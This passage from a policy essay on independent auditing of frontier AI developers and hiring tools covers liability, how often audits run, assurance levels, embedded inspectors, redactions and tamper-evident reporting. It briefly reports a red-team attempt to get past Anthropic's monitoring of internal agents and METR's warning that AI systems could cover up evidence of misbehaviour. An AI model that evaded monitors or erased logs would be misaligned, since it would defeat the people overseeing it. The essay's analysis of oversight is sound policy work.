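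The levy described above is fairer than exempting small vendors. An exemption would be simple, but it would leave applicants unprotected, since an unfair ranking does the same damage whoever sold the tool. An authority could also audit only the tool's test data and main results, and leave the paperwork to the vendor.

### False reassurance

An outside assessment can make people less safe if it leads them to stop checking for themselves. Suppose 20 hiring tools are unfair, and retailers' own trials would catch 12 of them, leaving eight in use. An auditor then starts certifying tools and catches half of the unfair ones. If retailers trust the certificates and stop running trials, ten unfair tools remain, two more than without the auditor. If they continue their trials, and the two checks miss tools independently of each other, only about four remain.

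The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more broadly that a badly built system of assessment could miss the most important ways that AI causes harm, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring tools as a requirement apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The criticism is fair, because a retailer with a clean New York audit can truthfully advertise that an independent auditor tested its tool for bias, even if nobody has tested it for bias against older or disabled applicants.

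Assessors should have to state what they did not examine. The FRONTIER bill requires verifiers to describe any material limits on their access and scope, and the published version must give reasons for redactions. Those descriptions should appear on the first page of the public summary. Under the July text, the developer writes that summary, so the assessor should approve it before publication.

### Liability shields

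The July text of the FRONTIER bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a model shut down an electricity grid and caused $3 billion in damage but no injuries, nobody could sue the verifier, even if it had deliberately lied. The bill forbids verifiers to mislead knowingly but sets no fine for it, so the main sanction is the loss of the licence.

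A verifier might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could cause billions in damage, and no insurer would readily cover the difference. Without the shield, careful organisations might refuse the work and leave it to those with nothing to lose. But complete immunity for financial losses goes much too far. Congress could cap a verifier's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fee from the developer, and remove the cap for deliberate deception. A careless verifier would risk money as well as its licence, but an honest mistake would not ruin it.

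Legal protection for the developer would be worse than immunity for the verifier. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved body had certified their models. Such a defence encourages developers to seek certification, but it also gives them a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER bill gives immunity to the verifier but not to the developer, and Congress should not extend it to developers.

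### The interests of those who argue for audits

Many of the people who know most about assessing AI would benefit from laws that require it. One estimate, cited by interface, is that the market for AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. The size of that estimate is a reason to be cautious about the forecasts, and about enthusiasm for compulsory audits from anyone who hopes to sell them.

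The Carnegie report discloses its contributors' positions. One of its writers works at Transluce, an assessor and one of the four organisations that OpenAI has chosen to work on its premises. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report would probably have been less well informed without such people, and their ties don't make its arguments wrong, but the ties do illustrate how small the field is. Assessors, developers and policy writers regularly move between these roles, so a rule that only forbids an assessor to own shares in the company it examines will miss most of the conflicts that matter.

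## How often and how closely to inspect

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have one outside audit a year. Under the FRONTIER bill, verifiers would report every six months. Whether either interval is short enough depends on how much changes between assessments and what the assessor can see.

### How far AI moves between two checks

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Researchers record how long skilled people take over each task, estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, a horizon therefore grows by a factor of

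2^(*t*/3.6).

| Time between checks | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.33 | 10-fold |

The best public models can now complete tasks of about 27 hours when the answers are checkable. If the trend holds, an auditor who returns after a year will find models that can complete tasks of about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. If each report takes three months to write, the latest published finding will be 15 months old just before a new one replaces it, and task length will have grown 18-fold in that time on the same trend.

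The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it allowing for errors in the human times, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would put yearly growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons are much less certain because a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them, but a constant error of this kind would not affect the growth rate. The true doubling time could differ if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

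Task length does not measure risk, however. A model with a five-hour horizon and the password to a company's main database may do more damage than a model with a 50-hour horizon in a secure sandbox. Danger can also rise suddenly, for instance when a model becomes able to finish a whole network attack instead of most of one. The trend is also based on tasks that a computer can grade. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics.

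The calculation is more useful for estimating how quickly evidence goes out of date. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous may be wrong within a few months, so assessors should repeat tests of frontier capabilities about every quarter. A finding about how a board handles warnings should stay valid longer. The trend is almost irrelevant to the hiring tool, whose abilities don't change until the vendor changes the tool or its underlying model.

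### Combining the calendar with event triggers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose matching the timing of checks to how quickly the thing being checked can change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, review major changes such as releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that can change overnight, such as a system's settings. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of those assumptions stopped being true. For example, a conclusion that a model is safe because it cannot reach the internet would lapse once the model was connected.

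Combining event triggers with scheduled checks helps assessors reach faults sooner. Suppose faults arise at random times and event triggers bring in an assessor within a week for 60% of them. The other 40% go unassessed until the next scheduled check.

| Arrangement | Average wait before an assessor looks |
|---|---|
| Yearly checks only | 6 months |
| Quarterly checks only | 1.5 months |
| Yearly checks and triggers | 2.6 months |
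| Quarterly checks and triggers | 0.75 months |

Scheduled inspections can also reveal whether developers are reporting the incidents that should trigger an inspection. If a developer reports no incidents for three months, a supervisor cannot tell whether none occurred or some went unreported. At the next scheduled visit, an assessor can count the events in the logs that should have been reported.

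A company that knows the date of its audit can postpone a risky training run until the assessor has left, or put extra staff on the monitoring desk that week. Unannounced visits prevent this. But if a supervisor visited at random, with a one in 12 chance each month, there would be a 12% chance of no visit in any given two-year period. A sensible rule would combine surprise visits with a maximum gap between them.

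METR already schedules some of its work by date and some by event. METR's *Updates* lists evaluations of particular models before their release, reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, and a three-week attempt in March to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The companies agreed to this work and no law set the schedule, so if a developer had refused all of it, no date or event would have required an assessment.

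### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's depth determines how much confidence it can justify. Brundage and colleagues divide that confidence into four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

| Level | What the assessor does | What the audit can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a time-limited check that relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Baseline for frontier AI now |
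| 2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across systems and internal processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company | Not yet feasible; early pilots |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, allowing for the possibility that the company is lying | That no deception has materially affected the findings | Not yet feasible; pilots after level 3 |

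METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release is a rough example of level 1. METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This kind of check provides a useful second opinion on the results Anthropic supplied, but gives an assessor little chance of noticing a result the company left out.

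Ruling out deception is much harder because the assessor must also look for things the developer has not mentioned. Suppose a developer's chips could perform 10^27 operations in a quarter, and its declared training runs and other work account for 80% of that. The remaining 20% is 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model above the American frontier threshold. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but the assessor would need trustworthy records from the machines themselves to know.

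Level 1 is too low a baseline for the leading developers. It mainly covers one system, while the failures at OpenAI in 2026 were in sandboxes, monitoring and response times shared by many models. Level 2 would cover these, and the largest companies can afford it now. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organizations that carry out assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for deeper audits, but their advice to begin levels 3 and 4 with pilots is cautious. For a hiring tool, an assessor who can choose the test applicants and run the tool herself already has good protection against deception without any of these audit levels.

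### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Some industries have inspectors based on site full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and its long-standing policy is to have at least two at each operating site. They have an office there, and the operator must give them immediate access to the plant, subject to the usual safety precautions. The operator's staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

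On a typical day, a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the overnight logs, attends the plant's planning meeting and walks through the equipment. She also watches tests and repairs, and follows up faults that the operator's staff have recorded. Specialists visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. Residents write findings but do not run the plant. The Commission grades the findings by their importance for safety, and can then increase inspections, impose fines or order a shutdown. A resident normally stays at one site for no more than seven years.

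This arrangement failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were on site. Rust-coloured deposits and filters that kept clogging were among the warning signs, but nobody understood what they meant. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that inspections had given the Commission inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. People who see a plant every day still need to know which oddities matter, and a resident inspector at an AI company would face the same difficulty with failures nobody has seen before.

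### Examiners based in large banks

The Federal Reserve assigns teams of examiners to the largest American banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does the same for those that are national banks. Many examiners have traditionally worked in the bank's offices. They read internal risk reports, question managers and examine particular businesses in depth. The law entitles them to the bank's books and records. They can rate the bank and demand that it correct a weakness, and their agencies can fine it or restrict its business. Agencies rotate the examiners in charge, often after about five years, and a senior examiner who leaves must wait a year before taking a paid job at the bank.

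There is evidence that this attention reduces risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisors' time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive more, even after allowing for their size and complexity. Their loans were less risky and they suffered less in downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. The study compared levels of attention in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of stationing supervisors inside a bank.

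The evidence of capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the company it supervises, is more direct but less systematic. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. In his 2009 report, he described how examiners deferred to bankers and how colleagues avoided open disagreement.

Rotating inspectors reduces this danger, but knowledge is lost when they leave. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that New York examiners had seen a need to examine that office years earlier but never did, and that their team had lost knowledge through staff turnover. Supervisors also need to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three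 times as many as at similar banks, but had been slow to force it to act.

AI companies could use a version of this model with shorter, overlapping postings. If two inspectors each served four years and started two years apart, each new inspector would join a colleague with two years' experience of the company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedding outside evaluators such as METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. Gyges adds, correctly, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Some of the essay's accusations about motives, however, go well beyond its evidence.

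METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the process, which allowed companies to leave silently. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence of risk. But a system of supervision should not depend on an assessor's willingness to risk its access.

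### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its closest look inside a developer so far, METR examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and development. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try those models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic paid no fee but provided free use of its models.

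Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
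| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. In informal polls, staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

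The deep access mattered most close to a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains one such threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. (Cotra works at METR but was not on the project.) In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less sure, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

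METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. An outsider who read only the August report could not have known how close the decision was.

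### What the redactions hid

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers where redactions mattered. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists these as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

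As a result, readers can examine the benchmark trend but not most of METR's reasons for attributing it to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that readers also cannot see the analysis of what might slow the research down. That analysis would help a government decide how urgently to act. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety work. It did so before METR had reached any conclusion. An assessor with a legal right to the data could have continued the check.

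Three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic show how access and openness can pull in opposite directions.

| Work published in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Check of Mythos 5.1, September | Company data, one interview, ten business days with the model | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Review of a misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
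| Assessment of research speed, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Nothing in it was redacted, but it also contained far less information that a competitor could use. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since accepted that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

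Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the evidence explained how to double the speed of AI research, publishing it could spread the danger METR was measuring. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and it could use the same reason to hide an embarrassing fact.

A better arrangement would give different readers different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text, while the public gets a summary or redacted copy. An official who had read the full text could settle disputes over redactions. Mowshowitz goes further, suggesting that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A routine right to the report would be better than a subpoena, because officials would receive it before a crisis gave them reason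 to ask.

### Access and security

Every assessor who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. If ten outside organisations each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A developer could reasonably object to sending its most sensitive files to all ten.

Assessors can reduce the danger. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even in private conversation, and lets only the people working on an evaluation see the model's answers. METR has also disclosed two of its own security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and others later probed its public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

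Working on the developer's premises avoids most copying. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Six METR staff now have workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But a company may be able to see which files an evaluator opens on its equipment, and so learn what she suspects. An embedded assessor therefore needs a private place for her notes and a way to contact the authority without using the company's network.

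Assessors can answer some questions without the deepest access. For example, they can time the response to an alarm without seeing the model's weights or training methods. Developers should have to give assessors access to their most sensitive material when a conclusion depends on it, and otherwise offer the least revealing evidence that would answer the question.

### Automated reporting to supervisors

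Even a resident inspector cannot watch thousands of AI agents at once. Software could send a supervisor a few figures each day, such as the share of agent activity under monitoring, the number of serious alerts and the time staff took to respond. The hiring vendor could send monthly shortlisting rates for each group of applicants. The supervisor would see a change in these figures within days or weeks.

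Large American power stations that burn fossil fuels have for decades measured their pollutants continuously and sent hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. When a monitor isn't working, the operator must fill the gap with an estimate, which generally becomes less favourable to the operator as the gaps grow. This gives operators a reason to keep the monitors working. A supervisor of AI could do something similar by counting every hour without logs as an hour without monitoring.

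The weakness is that the figures come from the company. Before July 2026, some OpenAI training runs had no monitors, a gap METR found later. A feed from OpenAI would have contained no alerts from those runs, which would have looked like good behaviour. METR also warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and advised companies to protect their observability tools, which record what a system does, as security-critical infrastructure.

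Cryptography can partly solve this. The company can give each log entry a digital fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, and send the latest one to the supervisor every evening. If somebody deletes Tuesday's entry on Friday, the later fingerprints will no longer match. This method detects only changes made after the evening's fingerprint is sent, and it cannot show that an entry was true or that the company logged everything.

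A supervisor can test for omissions by staging harmless violations that the company does not expect. If the system omits 20% of violations at random, the chance that 20 staged violations will all appear in the report is about 1% (0.8^20). Someone with good judgement must design the staged violations so that they look real and cover the places where nobody expects a problem.

### Too few qualified people

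METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Repeating it every quarter at six frontier developers would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or 15 full-time people working 44 weeks each. Those assessments would cover only one question. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy of having at least two resident inspectors at each site requires more than 100 inspectors for the country's nuclear plants.

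METR's main limit is now the number of people who understand frontier models, can tell when a test has gone wrong and do not work for a developer. Money is less of a constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The companies being assessed also want to hire the best candidates. During the Anthropic project, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

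AI can do some of the work, such as searching logs and repeating known tests. But METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, so for now people have to decide what to test. Governments can save specialists' time by having ordinary auditors check documents and response times, and by sharing test methods between countries. Until more specialists are available, supervisors should concentrate them on the few developers with the most capable models, and give each company fewer, deeper examinations rather than a yearly visit on every topic.
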